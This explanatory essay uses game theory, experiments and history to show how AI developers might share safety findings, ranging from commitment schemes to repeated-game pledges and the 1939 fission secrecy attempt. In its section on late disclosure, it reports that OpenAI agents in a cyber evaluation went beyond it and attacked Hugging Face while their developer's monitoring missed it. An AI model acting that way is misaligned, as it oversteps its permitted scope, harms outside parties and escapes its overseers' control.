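The total probability of silence is 0.7. The average grade behind it is (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7, which is 1.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.57. A laboratory with evidence of a 1 or a 2 does better by hiding behind that estimate, and a laboratory with a 3 or more does better by disclosing. So nobody wants to change course. The other possible patterns all fail this test:

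| Grades that laboratories hide | Listener's estimate after silence | Who would change course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1 and 2 would hide |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 would hide |
| 1 and 2 | 2.57 | Nobody |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.63 | 3 would disclose |
| 1 to 4 | 2.78 | 3 and 4 would disclose |

A laboratory that has no evidence is underrated because others conceal theirs. Its grade averages 3, but the listener estimates it at 2.57. A laboratory that knows it deserves a 1 gains more than a grade and a half by staying silent. Testing in secret also helps a laboratory, because it can disclose good results and hide bad ones. The listener's estimate of a laboratory with evidence then averages about 3.43. The laboratory would lose this advantage if the listener could see that a test had taken place.

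The result depends on how likely laboratories are to have evidence. If that probability rises above five in six, silence looks so suspicious that a laboratory with a 2 prefers to disclose. At nine in ten, the listener's estimate after silence is about 1.71, and only laboratories with a 1 hide their evidence.

Listeners can also learn whether evidence exists without learning what it contains. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors have some chance of finding out whether a company has received information. The higher that chance, the lower the threshold above which the company discloses. Suppose B has a 70% chance of learning that a silent A holds evidence, perhaps because an evaluator confirms that a test took place. If B expects A to hide 1s and 2s, it will value a hidden 2 at 1.5 when it learns that A holds evidence and at about 2.84 when it does not. The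 average is about 1.9, so A does slightly better by disclosing the 2, even though B had no way to see the grade itself.

It therefore matters why a laboratory is silent. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled both explanations and found that managers disclose only sufficiently good news under either one. As a company's shares become easier to trade, disclosure becomes more likely if investors know that the manager is informed and disclosure is costly, but it can become less likely if they are unsure whether the manager is informed. The model concerns share prices, and AI developers differ from listed companies in many ways. Still, B would be unwise to choose a remedy before it knows whether A is silent because disclosure would harm it or because B cannot tell whether A has anything to disclose.

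### How people respond to silence

The theory assumes that listeners ask why someone has told them nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with volunteers. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Since every receiver knew that the sender had a number and could show it for free, the numbers should have unravelled, with senders showing every number above 1.

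Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they did not see, so a sender with a low number was often right to hide it. A later paper, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, attributes this mistake to receivers partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and what the sender chooses to show.

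Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. A player who learns after every round that the hidden number was a 1 can become more suspicious. AI developers rarely get such feedback, since omissions are seldom discovered. The volunteers also knew that the missing information was a number between 1 and 5, while B does not know what is missing. But B's safety team has much more at stake than a volunteer and more time to think.

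The same economists also tested compulsory disclosure. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report a number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. A simple report gave the number, while a complex one gave a string of positive and negative numbers that the receiver had to add up. Senders chose complexity more than half the time. This usually benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in working out the total, even though they understood that senders were using complexity to hide bad news. A could similarly hand B every log from six months of testing. The failed safeguard test would be somewhere in the files, and A could truthfully say that it had withheld nothing.

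### What companies can show they have shared

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more signed over the following year. One commitment was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, safety concerns and attempts to get round safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of which concerned information sharing.

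| Indicator | Companies that scored a point | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part in a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 (100%) | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) | Companies' own public documents |
| Forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) | Largely membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 (12.5%) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

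The top row is flattering to the industry. All 16 companies had joined a body where they could share information, but Wang and colleagues found it unclear whether members of the government's consortium shared information about risks there. They credited only seven companies with belonging to a forum whose members do share such information.

The low score for sharing with governments does not show that 14 companies told officials nothing. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. A company scored zero if they found no public document good enough to earn the point. For this indicator, they also required the shared information to be non-public. A company that briefed officials privately and kept the arrangement itself secret would therefore score the same as one that told them nothing. The cut-off date also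 excludes the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed three months later.

Scoring silence as zero treats a company much as the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's model treats a salesman. It gives a company that shares information a reason to publish proof. But the buyer knows that the salesman has data to reveal, while Wang and colleagues could not know what each company had done in private. They acknowledged that a company might need consent from a government or another company to reveal that it had shared information, and might have good reason to conceal its security practices. The commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of most of what they had promised.

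Some of the scores also depend on judgment. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest. They blamed many of the disagreements on vague wording in the commitments and recommended that future commitments require proof the public can check, such as a report after six months on what each company had done to keep each promise. Such a report could confirm that a company had briefed an agency four times without revealing what it said, so readers would have less reason to mistake confidentiality for inaction.

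### Late, or not yet aware

A company cannot withhold information it does not yet have, but if it says nothing for three weeks after an incident, outsiders cannot tell from the silence alone whether it was hiding the incident, investigating it or unaware of it.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that two outside organisations published their reviews of the incident.

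If these dates are right, OpenAI was silent before 20 July because it did not know what its agents were doing. It can be criticised for poor monitoring, but a stricter duty to disclose would not have fixed that. The 37 days between OpenAI's discovery and its report are harder to judge. OpenAI knew the central fact throughout, but it still had to work out what had happened, and a hasty account might have been wrong or helped other attackers. The publication date also does not show who, if anyone, had been told privately before then.

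Delay matters most to developers who are running similar tests. A one-sentence warning on 21 July that agents in a cyber evaluation had reached systems outside it could help them protect themselves, even without a finished report. A company can send such a warning while it is still investigating, if the recipients accept that parts of it may be wrong.

To judge a delay in disclosure fairly, an outsider needs to know when the company first saw a sign of trouble, when it understood the cause, and when it told the victim, its rivals and the public. Laws that require incident reports must specify which of these dates the deadline runs from. In a voluntary arrangement, the company usually supplies the dates itself. The date when it understood the cause is the easiest to distort, because an engineer may have suspected the truth days before a manager wrote it down.

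### A sealed envelope

A company can make its dates more credible by publishing a claim in coded form and revealing its meaning later. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that they were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. He had kept the law to himself in the meantime, but could show that he already had it in 1676.

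A cryptographic commitment does this more reliably. If A wants to prove later what it knew today, it can proceed as follows:

1. A writes its report and saves the exact file.
2. A adds a long random number, which it keeps secret.
3. A runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 of them. This string is the report's fingerprint.
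4. A sends the fingerprint to B, which records the date.
5. Months later, A gives B the report and the random number.
6. B runs the same function on them and compares the result with the fingerprint it received.

If the two match, B can be confident that A has not altered the report since it sent the fingerprint, because changing even a comma produces a completely different string. To swap in another report, A would need two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 should take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any existing computer could make. B cannot work backwards from the fingerprint to the report, and the long random number stops it from finding the report by guessing. Without that number, if the report contained only a grade from 1 to 5, B could fingerprint all five possibilities and see which one matched.

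B can use the same method to protect itself. Before it hears A's warning, it can send A the fingerprint of its own research plans. If A later accuses B of stealing the reward change, B can reveal the plans and show that they already included the idea. Otherwise, A never sees them. A company could also send out the fingerprint of its incident log every evening, and later prove that an entry existed by a certain date. It could not prove that nobody knew earlier, because an engineer can suspect something without writing it down.

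B also learns from the fingerprint that A has a file. In the example with grades, this removes some of the doubt that protected laboratories with a 1 or a 2, since B now has reason to ask what the file contains. A can restore the doubt by sending a fingerprint every month, using a blank report when it has found nothing. It would then keep its proof of dates without revealing when it had made a discovery.

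The fingerprint doesn't guarantee that the report is true, because A can commit to a false report as easily as to an honest one. It also doesn't force A to open the file, although refusing would look bad. A could also prepare two reports, one alarming and one reassuring, send both fingerprints as if they concerned different matters, and later open whichever suited it. B can make this harder by agreeing with A in advance that each test gets one numbered fingerprint and that A must eventually open all of them.

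A list of planned tests helps more. If A commits to the list before running anything and reveals it afterwards, B can see that A planned twelve tests and reported nine. A can also combine the fingerprints of many results into one, using a Merkle tree, and then reveal one result and prove that it belonged to the original set while keeping the others secret. If A and B agree on the number of places in the set, B knows how many results it has not seen. But the list and the set cover only what A chose to include, so if A ran a thirteenth test and left it out, every fingerprint would still match.

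## How unequal gains decide whether a pledge holds

A fingerprint can prove what A knew and when, but it gives B no reason to respect the pledge. If A cannot prove misuse, or if B works in a country whose courts would not help A, B's main selfish reason to keep its word is that it wants A's future warnings. Economists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can react to each other's earlier choices.

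### When keeping a pledge pays

Suppose that A and B exchange findings every quarter. In any quarter, each company can keep the pledge or break it, by leaking a finding or by using it in a way the pledge rules out. A company that discovers a breach stops sharing for good. Five numbers describe each company's position:

- c is what it gains in a quarter when both companies keep the pledge.
- t is what it gains in a quarter when it breaks the pledge and the other company keeps it.
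- p is what it gains in each quarter after sharing has ended.
- δ (delta) is the weight it gives to the next quarter compared with this one. With a δ of 0.7, a gain of 10 next quarter is worth 7 now.
- d is the chance that the other company discovers a breach by the end of the quarter.

A pledge is worth having only if c is larger than p, and it is at risk only if t is larger than c. A company that breaks it gains an extra t − c at once, which is its temptation. It then risks losing c − p in every later quarter. Seen from today, the first of those losses counts for δ(c − p), the second for δ²(c − p), and so on. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1 − δ). Since the company suffers the loss only if the other side discovers the breach, the expected loss is d × δ/(1 − δ) × (c − p). The company keeps the pledge if that loss is at least as large as the temptation:

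d × δ/(1 − δ) × (c − p) ≥ t − c

Dividing both sides by c − p gives a more convenient form:

δd/(1 − δ) ≥ (t − c)/(c − p)

The right side is the extra gain from one breach, measured in quarters of sharing. If it equals 4, one breach brings in as much extra as four quarters of sharing are worth. The left side is the loss the company expects to suffer in return, measured in the same unit. The same condition applies to a company that plans to cheat every quarter until someone catches it, because after each undiscovered breach it is in the same position as before.

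Both companies have to pass this test. If B fails it and A knows that, A has no reason to share, however trustworthy A is. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) reaches a similar result for rivals who could each attack a search engine to promote their own content. When their costs and chances of success differ, the player with the greater temptation determines whether cooperation survives. For A and B, temptation matters only relative to the value of sharing, so a company with a large t may still keep the pledge if losing the other side's warnings would hurt it enough.

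### An honest leader and a tempted laggard

Let A be the leader and B the laggard, and suppose for now that each always discovers the other's breaches, so d = 1. The inequality then simplifies to δ ≥ (t − c)/(t − p). Both companies have a δ of 0.7.

| | Leader, A | Laggard, B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per quarter while both keep the pledge (c) | 3 | 3 |
| Gain in the quarter of a breach (t) | 5 | 11 |
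| Gain per quarter after sharing ends (p) | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest δ at which the company keeps the pledge | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value today of always keeping it | 10 | 10 |
| Value today of breaking it now | 7.3 | 13.3 |

A keeps the pledge and B breaks it because their gains from breaking it are so different. Negotiators might well have called the bargain fair, since both companies gain 3 a quarter from it and would fall back to 1 without it.

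The difference comes from how much each company can learn from the other. A laggard gains most from technical detail. If A explains the reward change, B can skip months of experiments, whereas A would probably learn little from B's training notes. As the leader, A gains more from its rivals' caution. If B tests for the dangerous capability before training further, A avoids the public anger that would follow a disaster at B and keeps its lead for longer. The United States had a somewhat similar interest when it shared basic nuclear safety and security technologies with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, because a safer Soviet arsenal protected Americans too.

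Each company can also gain from embarrassing the other. A could leak an incident at B to a reporter and win over some of B's customers, and a gain like this might explain A's t of 5. B could do the same to A, and could also use the reward change.

These roles may differ from one subject to another. Suppose that A leads in biology but B leads in protecting models from theft. In each subject, the leader has the numbers in the table and the laggard has a slightly smaller t of 9. If the companies make a separate pledge for each subject, the laggard in each needs a δ of at least 0.75, and both pledges fail. If they make one pledge covering both, a breach in either subject ends all sharing, so a company that cheats will cheat in both. It gets 14 that quarter and 2 a quarter afterward, instead of 6 a quarter. It needs a δ of at least (14 − 6)/(14 − 2), or about 0.67, to keep the pledge, so the joint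 pledge holds. This favors broad agreements between companies with different strengths, but a broad agreement does not help much if the same company leads in everything.

### Paying the laggard

A could also give B money, computing time or help with B's safeguards in return for keeping the pledge. Suppose A gives B something worth x at the end of each quarter in which B has kept its word. B then gains 3 + x per quarter. To match the 13.3 it could get by cheating, B needs 3 + x to be at least 0.3 × 13.3, which is 4, so x must be at least 1.

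But paying x leaves A with a gain of only 3 − x a quarter. A would do better to break the pledge and refuse to pay unless 3 − x is at least 0.3 × 7.3, or about 2.2, so x can be at most 0.8. A could also keep B's secrets and merely refuse to pay, but that becomes attractive only when x is above 1.4, so the limit is still 0.8. No payment works, because any payment big enough to keep B honest would give A a reason to cheat. Paying B in advance would be worse, because B could take the payment and break the pledge in the same quarter, and keeping B honest would then take about 1.43.

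A can combine a payment with a less detailed warning. Suppose A leaves out the exact reward settings, which reduces B's t from 11 to 9, and for simplicity c stays the same. B would still break the pledge without a payment, since keeping it requires a δ of at least 0.75. But the payment now needs to be only 0.4, well within the 0.8 that A can afford. With a payment of 0.5, B gets about 11.7 from keeping the pledge and 11.3 from breaking it, while A gets 8.3 from keeping it and 7.3 from breaking it. Without any payment, A would have to leave out much more, enough to cut B's t to about 7.7.

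In practice, a less detailed warning is usually less useful for safety too, so B's c would fall. If c fell below 2.6, even a payment of 0.8 would be too small. So A should remove details that help B build a stronger model and keep those that help B test one, as far as the two can be separated.

The arrangement also depends heavily on detection. With no payment and the original numbers, A keeps the pledge only if d is at least about 0.43. Under the repaired bargain, B needs to believe that A would discover a breach about 95% of the time, assuming that B still collects the payment if the breach goes undetected. An engineer who quietly steers her colleagues towards the right reward design leaves too little evidence for detection that reliable. Inspections and marked copies could raise d, and a fine could reduce t, but A would need large changes in both before it could rely on this bargain.

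Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons can receive help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects what they do with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar pact, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of winning are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither very small nor very large. A plausible reason is that a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to accept such a deal, while a leader far ahead has little reason to offer one.

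The nuclear bargain has critics, and *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a lively dispute over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Rewarding B with useful technology also has a drawback for A. If the computing time A gives B this year makes B a closer competitor next year, B's temptation to break its pledge may grow along with its reward for keeping it.

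### When one side expects to win soon

So far δ has been a fixed measure of patience. It also reflects how likely the relationship is to continue. Suppose that A would give next quarter a weight of 0.9 if it were certain still to need B's warnings by then. If A thinks there is a 10% chance of pulling so far ahead that it no longer cares what B tells it, its δ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If it thinks the chance is 50%, its δ is 0.45. Even A, with its modest temptation, would then break the pledge, because it needs 0.5. (The calculation assumes that a company that has won the race is no worse off for having cheated beforehand.)

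A laggard that expects to lose soon has a low δ for the same reason. B may decide that A's warnings will be useless to it if A is about to dominate the market, and that A's method is its last chance to catch up. A fixed end date is even worse, because if both companies know which exchange will be the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Since both then expect cheating in the last exchange, the threat of cancelling it doesn't deter cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange.

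*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this pressure between states. It argues that if the winner of a race to build AI far more capable than people could turn its lead into a decisive advantage, worry about losing could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. It also reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any such lead short-lived. If those analysts are right, a leader will still need its rivals' cooperation, and its δ should be higher than it supposes.

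A false story about a race can lower δ, because δ depends on what people expect. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. But they think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Officials in both countries would then have less reason to value next year's exchange of incident reports.

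*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave when they are ahead or behind. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice earned more immediately and moved the player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

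Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and that players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those ahead. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of being ahead was weaker. In one of the main analyses, it was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for each player's first move.

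These findings fit the inequality reasonably well, though they are exploratory and the volunteers had no secrets to protect. Players responded in kind to a partner's bad behaviour, and this kind of response makes the threat of ending an exchange effective. A player who was losing seemed to find a quick gain more attractive, much as B does.

### Trading one idea for the next

B might also keep its word because it wants A's next idea and can get it only by sharing one of its own. Jeremy Stein modelled this in *Conversations among Competitors* (2008) to explain why engineers at rival Silicon Valley firms, or fund managers competing for the same clients, would tell each other anything valuable and true.

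In his model, two competitors take turns. The first has an idea and can share it, keep quiet or pass on a useless version. If she shares it honestly, the second has a probability q of thinking of an improvement, which he can share in turn. He cannot think of the improvement without her idea. The conversation goes on until someone runs out of ideas or stops sharing.

Each idea reduces the cost of making a product, though each is worth only a fraction, β, of the one before. The firms compete for a share, θ, of their customers and have the rest to themselves. Suppose that the latest idea is worth v. By keeping it secret, a player gets an advantage worth θv among the customers the firms compete for. By sharing it, she gives up that advantage but may get further ideas back. The next is worth βv and arrives with probability q, the one after is worth β²v and arrives with probability q², and so on.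 Altogether the later ideas are worth v × qβ/(1 − qβ) on average, and she profits from them only among the 1 − θ of customers who are hers alone. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if:

(1 − θ) × qβ/(1 − qβ) ≥ θ

This simplifies to qβ ≥ θ. If there is a 70% chance of an improvement and each idea is worth 90% of the last, qβ is 0.63, so two firms will talk honestly if they compete for 60% of their customers but not if they compete for 70%.

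Stein found that if each player could think of new ideas just as easily without hearing the other's, honest exchange would be impossible, even in a conversation that might go on forever. A liar would weaken a competitor and lose nothing, because the competitor would discover the lie only after they had finished talking, so d in the earlier inequality is zero until then. When each idea builds on the last, a player who lies or keeps quiet stops getting new ideas herself, even if nobody catches her.

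This works well for some of what AI developers share. Two safety teams can spend months exchanging jailbreaks and defences, using each defence to develop a stronger jailbreak and each jailbreak to develop a better defence. A's main finding is less promising, because B could use the reward change immediately and would keep any improvement it made. Large AI developers also compete for many of the same customers, so θ is probably high.

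Stein then let the second player decide whether to start a new conversation with a third. The second player now has a series of ideas to give away and can expect only one in return at first. With q at 0.5, β at 0.95 and θ at 0.1, he will pass on a series of six ideas but not seven. Rough ideas can therefore spread through a whole industry while the most developed ones stay with a few people. The Frontier Model Forum's published examples of sharing, such as collections of jailbreaks, fit this pattern, though its members could have other reasons for caution.

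A could try to share its finding through a conversation of this kind. It might first describe the hazard, wait for B to send its own test results, and then explain a little more. Suppose A can divide the reward change into four parts, each of which would give B an extra 2 if misused, instead of 8 all at once. B's t is then 5 in any one quarter, and B needs a δ of only 0.5.

B still remembers the earlier parts, so it could keep its pledge through the first three and then misuse all four together, for the same gain of 8. Staged exchange helps only if the early parts lose their value by the time the last one arrives, or if B always expects another part worth waiting for. A should be especially careful with the part that makes the others usable.

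### Learning where a rival stands

Even if B keeps every promise, the finding in A's warning shows B roughly how far ahead A is. That knowledge could make B more careful or more reckless. In economists' and philosophers' models of technology races, the effect depends on the kind of race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams, so when e is 1, a rival's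 safe win is worth no more to a team than a disaster.

If every team knows the others' skill, the leader bases its caution on the gap between its skill and the next team's, because being more cautious makes it easier to overtake. It can raise its safety level to the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, before the rival would gain by cutting corners to pass it. With an e of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill, the less skilled teams take the risks and the more skilled ones can be careful.

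Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. Armstrong and colleagues described this as a case where everybody would be better off not knowing. The other two columns are more relevant to A and B, since each presumably has some idea of its own abilities. Revealing the other side's position makes a disaster more likely when the teams are bitter rivals, but less likely when they are milder rivals and cutting corners makes more difference to who wins.

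In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck by adding a number, m, that sets how decisive a small lead is. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, about 65% when m is 6, and about 88% when m is 20.

The earlier result changes when luck helps decide who wins. If a race is very decisive and enmity is high, open knowledge is still more dangerous than private knowledge, because two states that discover they are close will sacrifice safety for a tiny lead. If a race is less decisive, openness is safer. A state that finds it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and even close rivals gain too little from reducing safety. In one case from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, openness became more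 dangerous once decisiveness (m) rose above about 6. They suggest that races tend to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and more decisive near the end.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners could not check this, believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, suggests that credible information can have the opposite effect and speed up a race. It showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the Americans, who were close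 behind, launched their own satellite four months later.

These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right. The missile case is also a poor example of secrecy alone, because the Americans were reacting partly to a lie. It suggests that a claim nobody can check may be worse than silence, which is a reason for A to let B verify whatever A says about its own progress.

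These models imply that c depends on how B responds to A's warning. If the warning persuades B that it is hopelessly behind, B may slow down, and A gains more from sharing than it expected. If B learns that it is one reward change away from catching up, B may cut its safety testing, and A's c could fall below p, so A would do better not to share. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason to leave out technical detail. In its model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A recipe that helps it catch up could therefore cause the danger that the warning was meant to prevent.

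This does not justify total silence. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. compare cases in which all teams have the same kind of information. Their models do not let a company choose what to disclose, or let teams learn from each other how to make a system safer. A warning that tells B which test to run might reduce the risk by more than it increases it by revealing A's position. A can also partly conceal its position, for example by sending the test without saying which of its models failed it or when.

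### What the numbers leave out

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. A can estimate its own temptation, t, but has to guess B's, and B has reasons to mislead A. B will play down its temptation if it wants to hear the finding, and exaggerate it if A has offered to pay for good behaviour.

So A has to estimate how likely it is that B's side of the inequality holds. Suppose that A would lose 6 in the quarter when B broke the pledge, and would then get 1 a quarter as before. With A's δ at 0.7, sharing is worth 10 if B keeps the pledge and about −3.7 if it does not, while refusing to share is worth 3.3. A should share if it is at least 51% sure that B will keep the pledge. The threshold rises with the damage a breach would do, so if A stood to lose 20, it would need to be about 76% sure. A can learn more about B by first sharing a finding that would do little harm if misused, although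 a patient rival will behave well until it receives a finding more worth misusing.

A second difficulty is that the people in a company may not share its interests. B's board may value A's future warnings while one of the five people who heard the finding is about to leave for another laboratory. Her t includes a better job, and she will not be at B to suffer when A's warnings stop. The inequality therefore has to hold for each person with access, using that person's own values, and it may fail for one of them even if it holds comfortably for the company.

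Leaks by individuals also weaken a company's reasons for keeping the pledge. Suppose that each of the five has a 2% chance of leaking in any quarter, and that any leak ends the exchange. The chance of a quarter without a leak is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%, which lowers δ for both companies from 0.7 to about 0.63. Under the repaired bargain, with its thinner warning and payment of 0.5, B needs a δ of about 0.69. The bargain therefore collapses, even though neither company gains more from cheating or has become less patient. A could limit the damage by forgiving a leak that B reports promptly, but B could then disguise a deliberate leak as an accident.

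The third objection is that relative gains may be trivial beside a catastrophe that would harm everyone. If B's misuse of the reward change helped someone make a biological weapon, B's lead in chemistry would matter little to it. Suppose the misuse adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that B values at a loss of 400. B's expected gain from breaking the pledge then falls by 4, from 11 to 7. B now needs a δ of only 0.67 to keep the pledge, and it does so without any payment.

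For this to work, B has to believe the disaster could happen and dislike it much more than losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The teams in the race models cut corners even though they know a disaster would leave everyone with nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger grows when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each side then bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. A and B are closer to this case, since either company's model could cause the disaster.

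A shared danger also makes it harder for A to punish a breach. If a disaster at B would hurt A too, A will be reluctant to stop warning B, whatever B has done. B can predict this. If B expects A to keep sending its most urgent warnings after a breach, p is 2 instead of 1. With t at 7, B now needs a δ of (7 − 3)/(7 − 2) = 0.8 to keep the pledge, and it breaks the pledge after all. A can keep some leverage by deciding in advance which warnings it would give to anyone and which explanations it would give only to a partner that had kept its word.

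## Rivals outside the pledge, and the attempt to keep fission results secret

A pledge between A and B does not bind laboratory C, which may be working on the same reward change. If C finds and publishes the method, A and B's silence will not have kept it secret. Their silence also makes publishing more attractive to C, because C can claim the discovery without competition.

Suppose that keeping the method secret for a year is worth 10 to each member of a pledge, that the credit for publishing it is worth 5, and that each outsider has a 30% chance of publishing it during the year. With one outsider, the secret has a 70% chance of lasting the year, so silence is worth 7 and the members stay silent. With two outsiders, the chance falls to 0.7², or 49%, so silence is worth only 4.9 and a member would rather publish. A member that doubts another member's word has to count that member as another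 outsider, so the pledge can fail even if everyone who signed it wants it to succeed.

Nuclear physicists ran into this problem on the eve of the Second World War.

### A letter to Paris

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. If each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*).

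When Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939, he tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep any work on neutrons secret. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", according to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and thought a cautious scientist should play it down. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

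On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to try the same experiment. He later remembered the letter as a proposal for secrecy, but the original, which survives in their correspondence, is more tentative. He explained that he was writing only because he might have to send a cable in a few weeks. Physicists in America were discussing whether to hold back publications but had not decided. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy.

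Eight weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot, recalled that the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea.

Meanwhile, on 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming from fission at Columbia, and Fermi's group soon saw them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* in mid-March. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for holding the papers back indefinitely, and Fermi, who disagreed, accepted the majority's view. But Joliot, Kowarski and Hans Halban had made the same discovery, and *Nature* published their note in its issue of 18 March. (Weart gives 16 March, the date of a news release about the note.)

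Fermi now thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that silence would give the Americans an advantage, because they could read Joliot's results while Joliot learned nothing of theirs. Joliot would therefore eventually have to join them in keeping silent.

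On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, cabled the full proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. A paper's date of arrival would prove who had been first. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime, so a laboratory that joined would see everyone's results. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted it would work.

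### Why the French published

The French cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's results. The Washington physicists had seen only delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction, but a careless news release had misled the French by treating these as the discovery the proposal was meant to keep secret. Szilard quickly corrected the mistake, but Joliot still decided to publish. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5, and the journal published it on 22 April.

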